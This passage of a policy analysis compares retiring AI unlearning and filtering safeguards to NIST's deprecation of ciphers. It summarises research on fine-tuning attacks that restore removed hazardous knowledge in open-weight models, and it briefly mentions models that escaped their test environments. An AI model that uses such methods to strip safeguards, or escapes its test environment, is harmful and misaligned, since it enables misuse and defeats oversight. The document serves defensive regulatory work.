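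If a breakthrough against lattices breaks ML-DSA, NIST has a good alternative for signatures in SLH-DSA, which relies on hash functions. Its signatures are larger and slower to produce, so most users will probably prefer ML-DSA while they trust it. Key establishment is more vulnerable because ML-KEM is the only one of NIST's first three standards that covers it. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes instead of lattices, as a backup, but Vought's June 2026 memo still lists it only as a possible future standard. Until NIST finishes that standard, the main protection against a failure of ML-KEM is to combine it in a hybrid with one of the older algorithms that NIST is trying to retire.

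## Where does the comparison with cryptography hold, and where does it fail?

Cryptography is a good model for treating safety techniques as provisional, because in both fields a method earns trust when capable people attack it and fail. The comparison is weaker in other respects, since unlearning has no accepted unit of strength, regulators may have nothing to replace it with, and nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded.

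### Trust from surviving attacks

Nobody can prove that unlearning will permanently remove information from a model or that a cipher is unbreakable, so it makes sense to approve both kinds of method provisionally.

One objection to the comparison is that AI safety techniques have survived far fewer attacks than cryptographic standards. Rival teams spent two years attacking the candidates for AES, whereas the inventors of a safety technique usually choose the attacks themselves, and a technique that withstands one attack may fall to another. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, give an example from Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models. They trained models to keep refusing certain questions even after an attacker edits out the internal signal behind refusals. These models still refused at least 89% of the time under that attack, while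 ordinarily trained ones stopped refusing altogether. But after eight steps of fine-tuning, the smallest amount the researchers tried, both kinds refused no more than 20% of the time.

The objection is a good reason to approve few AI techniques and review them often, but it isn't a reason to avoid giving them statuses, which exist because trust in a method can change.

### Weak methods and weak attackers

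NIST's "deprecated" status fits many AI safeguards well, because a weak method may still stop weak attackers. In their paper on SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues distinguish between settings with and without an adversary. A defence that slows retraining can help prevent accidental damage to a safeguard, but it deters deliberate attackers only if they have little skill or money.

The comparison is weaker on who bears the risk. Under NIST's rules, the owner of the data decides whether to accept the risk of a deprecated algorithm. An agency that does so mostly endangers its own secrets, although these may include other people's medical records. A developer that publishes a weakly protected model benefits from the release, while most of the danger falls on strangers. So the developer should not decide whether the risk is acceptable. A regulator could count a deprecated technique as protection against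 accidents only, and ask for separate evidence about deliberate misuse.

### Retraining cost as a measure of strength

The closest equivalent in unlearning to bits of security strength is the amount of retraining needed to restore the knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measure this by counting how many tokens of medical text an attacker needs to bring a protected model up to the level of one trained on unfiltered data. They give the attacker whichever training settings work fastest. Their defence, also called DETER, combines filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered data, the developer takes one step that makes some of the removed medical documents less probable.

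Their results can be converted roughly into bits. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so

bits ≈ log₂(6 × parameters × tokens).

For their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, this gives:

| Defence | Tokens of medical text needed | Rough equivalent in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 49.1 |
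| Filtering whole documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | 49.7 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 50.3 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 53.5 |
| None: the attacker trains the whole model from scratch | About 21 billion, on all subjects | 66.8 |

DETER makes the attacker do 20 times as much work as filtering alone, which is a large improvement for this field but adds only about four bits of security. One modern AI chip, doing 300 trillion operations a second, could finish the retraining in about 43 seconds. Larger models take more computation to retrain. Retraining with the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used on their 6.9-billion-parameter models takes about 63 bits of work, but Maiwald and colleagues put the cost at under $100.

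As Proud and Fram point out, an attacker with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch, so no change to the weights can make recovery impossible. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, corresponds to about 86 bits, whereas NIST requires at least 112 for encryption. The units don't match exactly, since a single arithmetic operation is much less work than testing a key. But a cipher can make an attack require more computing power than anyone has, while a safeguard in a model's weights can at most make it require as much as training a new model, which large companies already do. Regulators therefore have to compare the computing power an attack needs with what likely attackers can obtain, and can't expect the kind of margin NIST requires.

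### Why the measured cost falls

A cipher can be made more secure with a longer key, which takes almost no extra work. Defenses that slow down retraining are much harder to strengthen. One such defense, SpecDef, has a multiplier that sets how unstable retraining becomes, and the attacker can counteract it by adding layers to the model. When Rosati and colleagues protected one layer with a multiplier of a million, the attacker had to add two layers. Raising the multiplier a thousandfold, to a billion, forced the attacker to add only one more.

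Estimates of how much retraining it takes to undo a safety technique also depend on which attack the evaluators tried. In the same paper, a model treated with RMU had still not reached 60% on hazardous biology questions after 510 steps at the lowest learning rate tested (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights). At a rate 30 times higher, it reached 60% in about 23 steps. An evaluator who tested only the lowest rate would have overestimated the number of steps an attacker needs by a factor of more than 20.

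The numerical precision of the published weights can also matter. Developers often train with 32-bit numbers but publish the weights as 16-bit ones, and the rounding can erase small changes. Proud and Fram made a model forget Perl, a programming language, then retrained it on eight examples at a very low learning rate. Rounding the weights removed about 82% of the programming ability that the retraining had restored, although the estimate is imprecise. When they used a learning rate at least ten times higher, almost all of the restored ability survived rounding. Rounding therefore does not stop an attacker, who can raise the learning rate, but it can mislead an evaluator who tests only low ones.

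The choice of exam matters too. By the measure in the table, DETER was about nine times as strong as filtering individual tokens. But when Glarou and Jaggi ran a longer attack, with about 16 million tokens, and tested the models on medical questions, the two defences ended with about the same result.

What a regulator wants to know is the cost of the cheapest attack:

strength today = the lowest cost among all attacks known today.

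Each new attack can lower this number but never raise it. This is also true of ciphers, and better factoring methods have forced people to use longer RSA keys. But cryptographers choose keys long enough that an algorithm stays usable after attacks improve moderately. AI safeguards have no such margin, and the dollar cost of breaking them falls even without a new idea, as chips get cheaper, somebody publishes a better dataset, or an AI coding assistant takes over work that used to need an expert.

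The amount of retraining an attacker needs is still the best measure available, because it describes what the attacker has to do. That amount varies with time and conditions, so a figure such as "two million tokens" means very little unless whoever quotes it also gives the date, the model, the data, the attack and the score the attacker had to reach.

### Findings that last for months

Cryptographers debated the key length of DES for more than twenty years before anyone publicly broke it, whereas the main evidence for filtering, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, August 2025), met a serious challenge after 14 months. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues reported that an adjustment to the weights, which takes little compute and leaves the model's answers unchanged, can remove much of the filtered model's resistance to relearning. After a short retraining, the adjusted filtered model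 correctly answered 69.3% of the questions it had trained on, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model without the adjustment.

Rosati and colleagues seem to go too far in suggesting that filtering may provide little or no resistance once such adjustments are taken into account. On questions they had kept out of the retraining, the adjusted filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%. Each figure is an average of only three runs that varied by several points, so the remaining gap could be real or chance. The retraining was also far shorter than the longest runs in *Deep Ignorance*. But the result is good evidence that the size of filtering's advantage depends on the attack, and a rule written in 2025 around the original figures would already need review.

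NIST would struggle to match this pace with its ordinary reviews, which take a median of about 13 months. But cryptographic schemes can also fail suddenly, and current unlearning methods are more like SIKE, which was broken while still a candidate, than like AES. They are young, few outsiders have tested them, and competing methods keep changing. A regulator that followed NIST's example closely would treat them as candidates and not mandate any yet.

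### No AES in reserve

When NIST withdrew DES, agencies could switch to AES, and they could replace SHA-1 with SHA-2. But a regulator that retires a failed unlearning method may have no proven replacement to offer.

Proud and Fram looked for a method that removes a chosen ability from a finished model, withstands attack, and leaves similar abilities intact. They tested methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, including the programming language Perl. None of the methods met all three requirements.

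Their programming experiments show why this is hard. When they applied RMU to all 36 layers of a model, the model lost its ability in Perl slowly at first. Then the share of problems it could solve fell from 46% to 11% in six training steps, too suddenly for the researchers to stop at a chosen point. Three of five separate runs damaged the model's ability in another language, Bash, before removing enough Perl. When the researchers added Bash to the material the model was supposed to keep, all five new runs still damaged Bash first. Editing a single layer was much cleaner, and every run stopped where the researchers wanted, but training on eight examples then restored at least half of what each model had lost.

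Reflection also tried four methods that locate the knowledge first and then edit only that part of the model. None clearly beat editing without locating it. The paper concludes that unlearning applied to a finished model can't by itself support a claim that an open-weight release is safe. Reflection would benefit from a method that worked, which makes its negative result more convincing. The paper also states that open-weight models are not yet capable enough for this kind of removal to be critical. That claim deserves more caution, because it suits a company that publishes such models.

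Casper and colleagues suggest that methods applied after training may face fundamental limits, and propose intervening during pretraining instead. DETER does this, with promising early results. Its advantage over filtering grew from threefold in a model with 113 million parameters to twentyfold in one with a billion, with little loss of general ability. However, it reduced the model's ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine, more than filtering did. Only one team has reported results for DETER, from tests on small models and one subject. Even if it works on large models, developers have to use it from the start of training, so it can't repair a model that is already trained.

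The lack of a successor makes retirement harder but doesn't rule it out. Governments could fund a competition like the one that produced AES. An AI regulator also has a fallback that NIST lacked, because a developer without a working safeguard can keep its weights private and control access to the model. An agency without an approved cipher had to stop sending secrets or send them unprotected. Keeping weights private hurts the researchers and small companies that depend on open weights, but leaving the failed technique on the approved list would not give them a safe model either.

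### Downloaded weights and intercepted messages

Retiring a safety technique does not change model weights that people have already downloaded, just as retiring a cipher does not protect an encrypted message that a spy recorded years ago.

A downloaded model is a worse problem than an intercepted encrypted message. Anyone can download public weights, while a spy has to intercept a particular message. If an old encrypted file contains passwords, its owner can change them, but there is no similar remedy for leaked knowledge of how a virus works. Many secrets also lose their value with time, whereas a method of making a pathogen more contagious could stay dangerous for decades.

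In other respects the model may be less worrying. An intercepted message might be the only source of a secret, while most of the information in a model comes from documents that exist elsewhere. A newer open-weight model might also provide the same information without any safeguard, in which case attackers would gain little by breaking the old model's safeguards. The harm from a failed technique therefore depends partly on what else attackers can get at the time.

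### What "legacy use" could mean for a model

The closest equivalent to NIST's "legacy use" would let people keep using already released models but stop developers from relying on the retired technique in new ones.

This should also cover modified versions. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines on the AI Act that someone who modifies a model with systemic risk can become its provider, and must then notify the Commission and meet the duties for such models. A company that substantially retrains an old model and publishes the result could not rely only on the original developer's compliance.

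People who use the old model for ordinary work should usually be able to continue. A hospital that uses it to summarise notes isn't the danger, and making the hospital stop would not take the weights away from anyone else.

Barker and Roginsky recommend treating data handled under legacy use as no more secure than unprotected data, and marking it clearly for users. A model's developer would similarly warn users on the download page which technique had failed and when. Companies that build products on the model would assume the safeguard is missing and add their own filters. Officials would assess the model as if it had all the knowledge the technique was supposed to remove.

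Hosting limits are more controversial. A regulator could tell the developer and the main download sites to remove the model or restrict who can get it. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy would enforce a ban through hosting platforms and cloud companies. This, MacCarthy answers, would push dangerous models underground along with stolen credit cards and illegal drugs, making them unattractive to ordinary users.

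MacCarthy overstates how much attackers depend on these services. People who already have the weights can pass them on directly, and many smaller models run on personal computers. But a limit can still help by making a model harder to find for people who act on impulse or lack technical contacts. Platforms should probably start with copies whose safeguards have already been removed, because these save attackers the trouble of retraining.

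Removing the original also has a drawback, since researchers need old models to study why the technique failed. A platform could keep the original available to people who verify their identity. This need not conflict with open-source rules, because the European Commission's guidelines accept user verification for openly licensed models as long as it doesn't unfairly discriminate.

### EU powers over models already on the market

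The EU can already act against a released model. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission may also ask for new safeguards if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the EU. The guidelines list these powers alongside fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so providers have good reason to cooperate. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

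The Act exempts providers of smaller open-source models from some documentation duties, but the exemption doesn't cover the most capable models, those with systemic risk. Open weights make the evidence easier to collect, because officials or outside researchers can run a relearning test without asking the developer for access.

Powers to withdraw or recall a model are much weaker in practice. In product law, withdrawal generally means a company stops supplying a product, and recall means it gets back what customers already have. A provider can withdraw an open-weight model from its own website and ask platforms to do the same, but it can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

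Before asking for any of these measures, the AI Office may hold a formal dialogue with the provider. If the provider promises new safeguards, the Commission can make the promise binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This could cause trouble if the provider promises to use an unlearning method that later fails. Article 93 itself has no provision for reopening such a decision, so the Commission should make the provider promise a result rather than a method, or state in the decision that a successful attack would reopen it.

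Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, according to the European Commission. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that providers need not retrain these models or make them unlearn anything if that isn't feasible, but must disclose and justify any missing information. This disclosure requirement suggests that the Commission was thinking mainly of records about training data, so the exception might not excuse a safeguard that has failed. Even if it did, the developer could still publish a warning and take down its own copies without retraining the model.

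### Developers who complied at the time

Suppose a developer used an approved unlearning method in good faith, and a year later researchers showed that the method only suppressed the knowledge it was meant to remove. Fining the developer for the original release would be unfair and would discourage others from adopting approved methods, since approval would give them no protection. But if the developer kept complete protection, it would have no reason to warn anybody or take the model down.

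A reasonable compromise would protect the developer from penalties for the release itself. From the date the technique is retired, the developer would have to publish a warning, notify the platforms that host the model, and stop using the technique to justify new releases. It could be penalized for failing to do so.

EU law offers some of this protection. Under the guidelines, the Commission may reduce a provider's fine for following the code of practice, but it doesn't have to. The code is meant to serve only until Europe has harmonised technical standards. A provider that follows one of those standards gets stronger protection, because it is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. If a future standard named an unlearning method, a developer could use that presumption to defend the method even after researchers had broken it. Officials would then need to withdraw that part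 of the standard quickly.

Basing protection only on the official retirement date would also let a developer that expected a technique to lose its approval rush out several models the week before, and nobody could recall them afterwards. Protection should therefore depend on what a competent developer could have known at the time of release, including any successful attacks that its own staff had kept secret. This would require developers to keep dated records of the exact version they used, the tests they ran and the attacks they knew about. NIST's guidance on old signatures uses secure logs for a similar purpose.

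People harmed by a model might also sue its developer, whatever the regulator decides. Many countries let a manufacturer defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the product. That defence might have worked for a developer that relied on unlearning in early 2024. It would be much harder to make for a model released today, because Deeb and Roger published their relearning tests in October 2024 and several other teams have since found the same weakness.

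## What evidence should change a technique's status, and who should decide?

One credible published break should be enough to deprecate a safety technique for open-weight models, and an independent replication should be enough to disallow it. Regulators can wait longer for closed models, because developers can still add other protection to them. No existing body is well placed to decide this alone. The EU's AI Office has the legal power but few staff. The UK's AI Security Institute has the expertise, but neither it nor the US centre has legal power, and the US centre's independence is in doubt.

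### Possible triggers

Acting on a single published attack is the fastest option, since a regulator could change a technique's status within days of reading the paper, but one result can be wrong. The attack may have taught the model the facts instead of recovering them, or the outcome may have been luck. In their comparison of ten defences, Rosati and colleagues retrained a model that had unlearned hazardous biology through gradient ascent with a term to protect other knowledge. At one setting the attack took 223 steps on average, with a spread of 248. Those figures would fit three runs in which the attack succeeded twice after about 80 steps and had not succeeded in the third when the test stopped at 510. A team that did only the third run would have called the method robust.

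Replication by another team, using its own code, guards against such accidents. But nobody has to do it, and academics get little credit for repeating somebody else's experiment. No outside team seems to have retested the distillation or minor-components methods, for example. If a rule requires replication before a technique's status can change, the regulator needs to pay for it and set a deadline of perhaps 60 days. Otherwise a failed technique could keep its approval indefinitely.

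A regulator could also state an attacker's budget in advance, and retire the technique once somebody restores the knowledge for less than, say, $10,000. This ties the decision to the threat, but the test has to include the best attack that the money can buy, because a technique can too easily pass a test against one fixed attack. Rosati and colleagues tested TAR, a method built to resist retraining. At the lowest learning rate, 510 steps of retraining raised the model's score on hazardous biology from 29% to only 31%. At a learning rate five times higher, about 126 steps raised it to 61%.

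Failure across several models is good evidence that the weakness lies in the method and not in one unusual model. Requiring such evidence before taking any action would be slow, though, because even the broadest comparison so far, which covered ten defences, used a single model with 8 billion parameters. Results on several models are more useful for deciding how widely to retire a technique. NPO, for instance, held up fairly well on celebrity facts in one model but much worse in another.

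A technique should be deprecated once a credible break is published. A break should count as credible if the team released its code, repeated the attack several times and, for comparison, ran it on a model that was never taught the material. If the break is replicated within the stated budget, the technique should be banned for the kind of model tested, and failures on other models should widen the ban.

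### Attacks designed against the method

The people who invent a method usually choose the attacks used to test it. They may spend months tuning the method against those attacks but have little reason to spend months strengthening the attacks. When an attack fails, it is natural to record a success and move on, although the attack might have worked with a different learning rate.

Some defences, such as SpecDef, stop every standard attack but fail against one that exploits how they work. A regulator that counted only standard fine-tuning attacks as evidence would have left SpecDef on the approved list. Its inventors published the weakness themselves, but few teams examine their own work that critically, so a regulator can't rely on developers to do so.

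A better rule would require an attack designed against the method, both before approval and at every review. An outside team would get the code, a full description and a few months, and the regulator could pay a bonus for a successful break. The team would also need the model from before unlearning, because the recovered share is calculated by comparing the two versions. The EU's code of practice could help. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise independent evaluators free access to the version of a model with the fewest safety mitigations, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier safe one.

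### The costs of the two errors

A regulator can err by retiring a sound technique or by keeping a failed one, and guarding against one error makes the other more likely. Suppose, for example, that several developers plan to release open-weight models in the next six months, and all of them rely on the same unlearning method.

- Disallowing the method costs $40 million in delays and rework, whether or not it is sound.
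- Leaving it acceptable costs nothing if it is sound, and $360 million in expected harm if it has failed.
- Deprecating it costs $10 million in extra tests. If it has failed, there is another $90 million of harm from models that developers release anyway.

If *p* is the probability that the method has failed, the expected costs in millions of dollars are

keep = 360*p*,  deprecate = 10 + 90*p*,  disallow = 40.

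| Probability of failure | Keep | Deprecate | Disallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 12 | 40 |
| 20% | 72 | 28 | 40 |
| 60% | 216 | 64 | 40 |

Keeping the method leads to the smallest loss when *p* is below about 4%, deprecating it does when *p* is between about 4% and one third, and disallowing it does when *p* is above one third.

New evidence changes *p*. Suppose the regulator starts with *p* at 3%, then sees a credible break that is ten times as likely to appear if the method has failed as if it is sound. The odds of failure rise from 3:97 to 30:97, so *p* is now about 24% and the regulator should deprecate the method. A replication that is equally strong evidence raises the odds to 300:97, or about 76%, and the regulator should disallow the method.

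A 3% initial probability that unlearning fails is generous to the method, given that all ten earlier defences failed in Rosati's comparison. A regulator who started at 50% would not approve it.

The results depend heavily on the harm figures, which are the hardest to estimate. If the harm were a tenth as large, as it might be for a less dangerous subject, a ban would never be justified, and deprecation would be worthwhile only above 37%. The example also omits some effects of false alarms. A regulator that often retires sound methods will discourage companies from developing new ones, and may push them towards untested alternatives. Still, wrongly retiring a technique is easier to correct than wrongly keeping one, because the regulator can restore the technique but nobody can recall an open-weight model that has already been released.

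### When to deprecate first

Deprecation suits the period when one convincing attack has broken a technique but no one has replicated the result. The technique would still count as protection against accidents, but a developer who wants to publish weights would have to run the new attack on its own model and show that the model withstands it.

The middle status is a poor choice if somebody has already packaged the attack as a free tool, because the weak attackers whom the technique used to stop can then use that tool. The status can also last too long, as NIST's stopgap approval of Triple DES did. Every deprecation should therefore come with a date on which the technique becomes disallowed unless new evidence has cleared it.

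### Who could decide

| Body | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISSI | Strong on retiring standards; small AI team | Weakening | Slow in ordinary reviews | Voluntary agreements with AI companies |
| EU AI Office and scientific panel | Up to 60 outside experts; few staff | Panel strong; the Office is part of the Commission | Two weeks to handle an alert | Strong, over individual models |
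| UK AI Security Institute | Very strong | Part of government; relies on companies' cooperation | Potentially fast | None |
| Private standards bodies | Strong, mostly from industry | Weak | Slow | Indirect |

NIST knows more than anyone about retiring technical standards. Its AI work belongs largely to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre's NIST page describes work that fits the job of deciding a technique's status fairly well, including tests of models for biological and chemical risks. The centre has also assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. But it works through voluntary agreements and standards, and its duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. An official with that duty might hesitate to announce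 that a safeguard used by American companies had failed.

The centre also has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more attention and money, while critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials will move to the White House altogether.

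Congress could strengthen the centre. A June 2026 bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would require its director to evaluate and improve defences against "model tampering", which seems to cover retraining that removes a safeguard. This duty is close to what a retirement system needs, although companies would still take part by agreement. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes another useful tool, a new NIST platform that grades models on exclusive data. If the questions for a relearning test stayed private, developers couldn't tune a method to pass it.

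The European Commission can request documents from a developer (European Commission, *Article 91*), and its AI Office can evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission can fine companies that refuse to cooperate. It may also appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations, and it will probably have to, because the evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes complaints in Brussels about the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

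The same chairs cited the UK's AI Security Institute as the model for recruitment. It pays technical staff far more than government normally does, sends recruiters to California, and has hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It has no regulation to enforce, so it could publish that a technique had failed but couldn't make anyone stop using it. Its staff also helped write *Deep Ignorance*, so someone else should judge filtering.

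Private standards bodies usually write standards by consensus in committees, and many committee members work for companies that will have to comply. Those members understand the technology well, but a company that relies on a technique to comply can delay the decision to retire it. Private bodies move quickly mainly when one company controls access to users, as Google does with Chrome. The nearest equivalents in AI are the sites that host model weights, but a developer can always use a different site.

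Ideally, one body would test a technique and another would decide its status. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises a US executive order for failing to separate these roles. The order has the director of the NSA both set the classified threshold for the most capable models and decide which models exceed it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, assess the evidence before agencies decide.

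For Europe, that suggests leaving the decision to the AI Office and paying a technical institute to run the tests. In the US, NIST would be the natural choice to assign statuses if Congress protected it from White House pressure and made its decisions binding.

### Qualified alerts

The EU's scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it may do so when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the company.

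*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* requires a majority of the panel, at least 31 of its 60 members, to vote for an alert. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or request measures from the company. If it does none of these, it closes the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information, so a hesitant official could take much longer.

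Panel members can start work on an alert themselves, and can't have a job or contract with an AI company that could affect their independence. If they need a developer's documents, the member in charge of the task can ask the Office to get them, provided at least a third of the panel supports the request. But the regulation pays members only for tasks the Office has requested, so they would apparently have to prepare their own alerts in their spare time.

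A qualified alert is poorly suited to retiring a technique because it concerns a model, so the panel can't use one to declare that RMU no longer works. The panel could send an alert about the most dangerous model that relies on RMU and publish a separate opinion on the method as part of its work on evaluation. Developers of other models would then find it hard to claim that they didn't know about the problem with RMU.

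The panel is very new. The Commission took almost a year to recruit it, from June 2025 to June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). It first met in person on 23 November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions no alerts. It says that members are still setting priorities in areas such as evaluation and biological risk, and have contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped their test environments.

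### Evidence that is dangerous or hidden

If some evidence might help attackers, a regulator could publish the new status, the models affected and a rough cost of the attack, and show the details only to a few outside reviewers bound by secrecy. The EU's panel could review those details, since its members already have to follow the Commission's rules on classified information.

Such cases should be rarer than in cryptography. Most attacks on unlearning are ordinary fine-tuning, which attackers already know about, and researchers can demonstrate them on harmless subjects such as Perl. A paper can leave out the dangerous part, which is usually the virology text used for retraining. Secrecy also limits outside scrutiny. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but didn't release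 it, so outsiders can't check whether its tests would detect suppressed knowledge.

Developers often hold the best evidence because they have the original model, the training data and the computing power to try hundreds of attacks. But a company that finds a break in its own safeguard may have to delay a release, so it has good reason to keep quiet. It has less reason to keep quiet about a break in a rival's method, which is another argument for replicating results before a ban.

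Regulators should require developers to report, within perhaps two weeks, any successful attack on an approved technique, including attacks on their own models. Developers could get the full transition period if they report promptly and lose it if they hide the result. Staff also need a safe way to report, and the chairs of the EU code recommended a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers.

The code also bars signatories from retaliating against independent evaluators who follow certain conditions, and normally from delaying publication by more than 30 business days. Signatories can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. Because the company makes that judgement about its own product, it should need the AI Office's agreement.

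### An emergency route

Sometimes even a few weeks is too long. Suppose a researcher privately shows a regulator that one hour of retraining restores the knowledge of nerve agents that a safeguard had removed from a model, and a company plans to release an open-weight model with the same safeguard on Friday. The regulator needs to be able to suspend the technique for new open-weight releases immediately, without a public consultation.

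The power to suspend a requirement is easy to misuse, so a suspension should expire after about 90 days. In that time, the regulator would publish its reasons, invite comments, and have people who took no part in the first decision review the evidence. NIST's record suggests this is feasible. In September 2021, it withdrew three old guides only ten days after comments closed, although those were easy cases.

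If the regulator misses the deadline, the technique should become deprecated instead of returning directly to acceptable status. Otherwise a broken method could regain full approval because the regulator was short of staff.

### An invented case over 18 months

Blot is an imaginary method for unlearning virology. The regulator budgets $10,000 for attacks, and the method fails if an attack within that budget gives a recovered share above 0.5.

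| Month | Evidence | Status | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two outside teams design attacks on Blot for three models; the highest recovered share is 0.15 | Acceptable | Regulator publishes the results and the exact version tested |
| 8 | A university team publishes a new attack that costs $600 and gives a recovered share of 0.80 on one model | Acceptable, under review | Public notice within a week; developers have 30 days to hand over their own results |
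| 9 | Regulator's staff rerun the code; a never-taught model gains little from the same retraining | Deprecated | Immediate for new releases; end date set for month 18 |
| 12 | Two paid laboratories repeat the attack with their own code on three models, with recovered shares of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.20 | Deprecated; ban proposed | 30 days for comments |
| 13 | A commenter points out that the third test used too low a learning rate; a retest gives 0.65 | Deprecated | Regulator publishes the retest |
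| 14 | All three models have now failed | Ban confirmed | One month for open-weight releases, four for closed models |
| 15 | No new evidence | Disallowed for new open-weight models | Developers add warnings to models already released |
| 18 | No new evidence | Disallowed for all new models; legacy use for old ones | Original end date kept |

A developer planning to publish weights in month 10 would have to run the $600 attack first. If the model failed, the developer could keep the weights private or find another safeguard. A developer with a closed model would have nine months from deprecation to replace Blot, because it could rely on its other protections and update the model later.

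If the laboratories had failed to reproduce the attack in month 12, the regulator would have made Blot acceptable again, and developers would have lost three months to extra testing. If the university team had privately told the regulator about the attack in month 8, with a large open-weight release due the same week, the regulator could have used the emergency route to suspend Blot that day.

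## How can a rule be worded so that a failed technique can be replaced?

A rule is easiest to repair if the law sets the result developers must achieve and an agency keeps a separate, dated list of the techniques that count towards it. When a technique fails, the agency can take it off the list while the developers' duty stays in force. Legislators have also tried naming a technique in statute, referring to an outside standard, and setting dates for review or expiry. Promised reviews often miss their deadlines. UK departments, for example, complete fewer than 40% of theirs on time.

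### A technique fixed in statute

In 1998 the US Congress wrote a particular kind of video copy protection into Section 1201(k) of the U.S. Code's copyright title. The section gave manufacturers 18 months to make new VHS recorders respond to "automatic gain control" copy protection, which adds pulses to a film's video signal. The pulses don't affect the picture on a television, but they disrupt the circuit that a recorder uses to adjust the signal's strength, so the copy is too distorted to enjoy. Congress also barred manufacturers from redesigning their recorders to avoid a second technology, colorstripe, which puts distracting lines across the copied picture.

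Seltzer (2006) points out in *Internet Law 2006* that this was an exception. Elsewhere in section 1201, Congress declined to require electronics companies to design their products around any particular protection measure.

The drafters set careful limits on the rule. They exempted professional recorders, second-hand machines, and Beta recorders until annual US sales reached 1,000. They also barred film companies from using the technology to block home copying of ordinary free broadcasts. But they provided no way to change the technology. Section 1201(k) defines the technology's name as the industry understood it on the day of enactment. The section has no review clause or expiry date, and it gives no official the power to approve a successor. The 2024 text of the Code lists no amendment to the section.

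DW's *Production of VCR recorders ends* (2016) reports that Funai, the only company still making video recorders, was stopping production. The requirement remained in force, but by then its fixed wording did little harm because it applied to hardly any new machines. A statute that named an unlearning method would probably do more harm, because it would apply to every new model until the legislature amended it.

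An older section of the same title is more flexible. The U.S. Code's *Chapter 10. Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media* requires digital audio recorders to use either the Serial Copy Management System, which lets people copy an original but not copy the copy, or an alternative. The alternative can be a system with "the same functional characteristics" that can exchange the same information with other devices, or any other system the Secretary of Commerce certifies as preventing unauthorised serial copying.

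This wording works well when a better technique appears, because a manufacturer can adopt it without waiting for Congress. It is less useful when a technique turns out to be broken, because the original system remains acceptable whatever researchers discover about it, and a rival that works the same way may have the same flaw. An AI rule would need to let an official remove techniques as well as add them.

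### References to an outside standard

Legislators often leave technical details to a standards body and refer to its document. A fixed reference adopts one edition, such as "the 2027 edition of the unlearning standard". A moving reference adopts whichever edition is latest.

US federal regulations use fixed references to outside documents. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits each reference to the edition that the Director of the Federal Register approved, and excludes later revisions. The agency must give the document's title, date and edition, according to the eCFR, the online version of the regulations. To adopt a new edition, the agency must publish a notice of the change, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation* (2022). Companies can therefore find out exactly which text binds them, and a private committee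 can't change the law by editing its own document.

The disadvantage is that somebody has to keep the references up to date. In an old Federal Register notice, officials complained that many regulations cited documents that their publishers had since revised. Some agencies were enforcing the newer editions without announcing the change, so a company could follow the printed rule and still fail an inspection. The officials thought the best remedy was to withdraw every existing approval and make agencies apply again for the documents they still used.

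A moving reference avoids this problem but gives lawmaking power to whoever writes the standard. If a committee full of AI companies weakened its unlearning standard, the legal duty would weaken the same day. The committee could also leave a failed method in the standard for years, and the latest edition would then be no better than the first.

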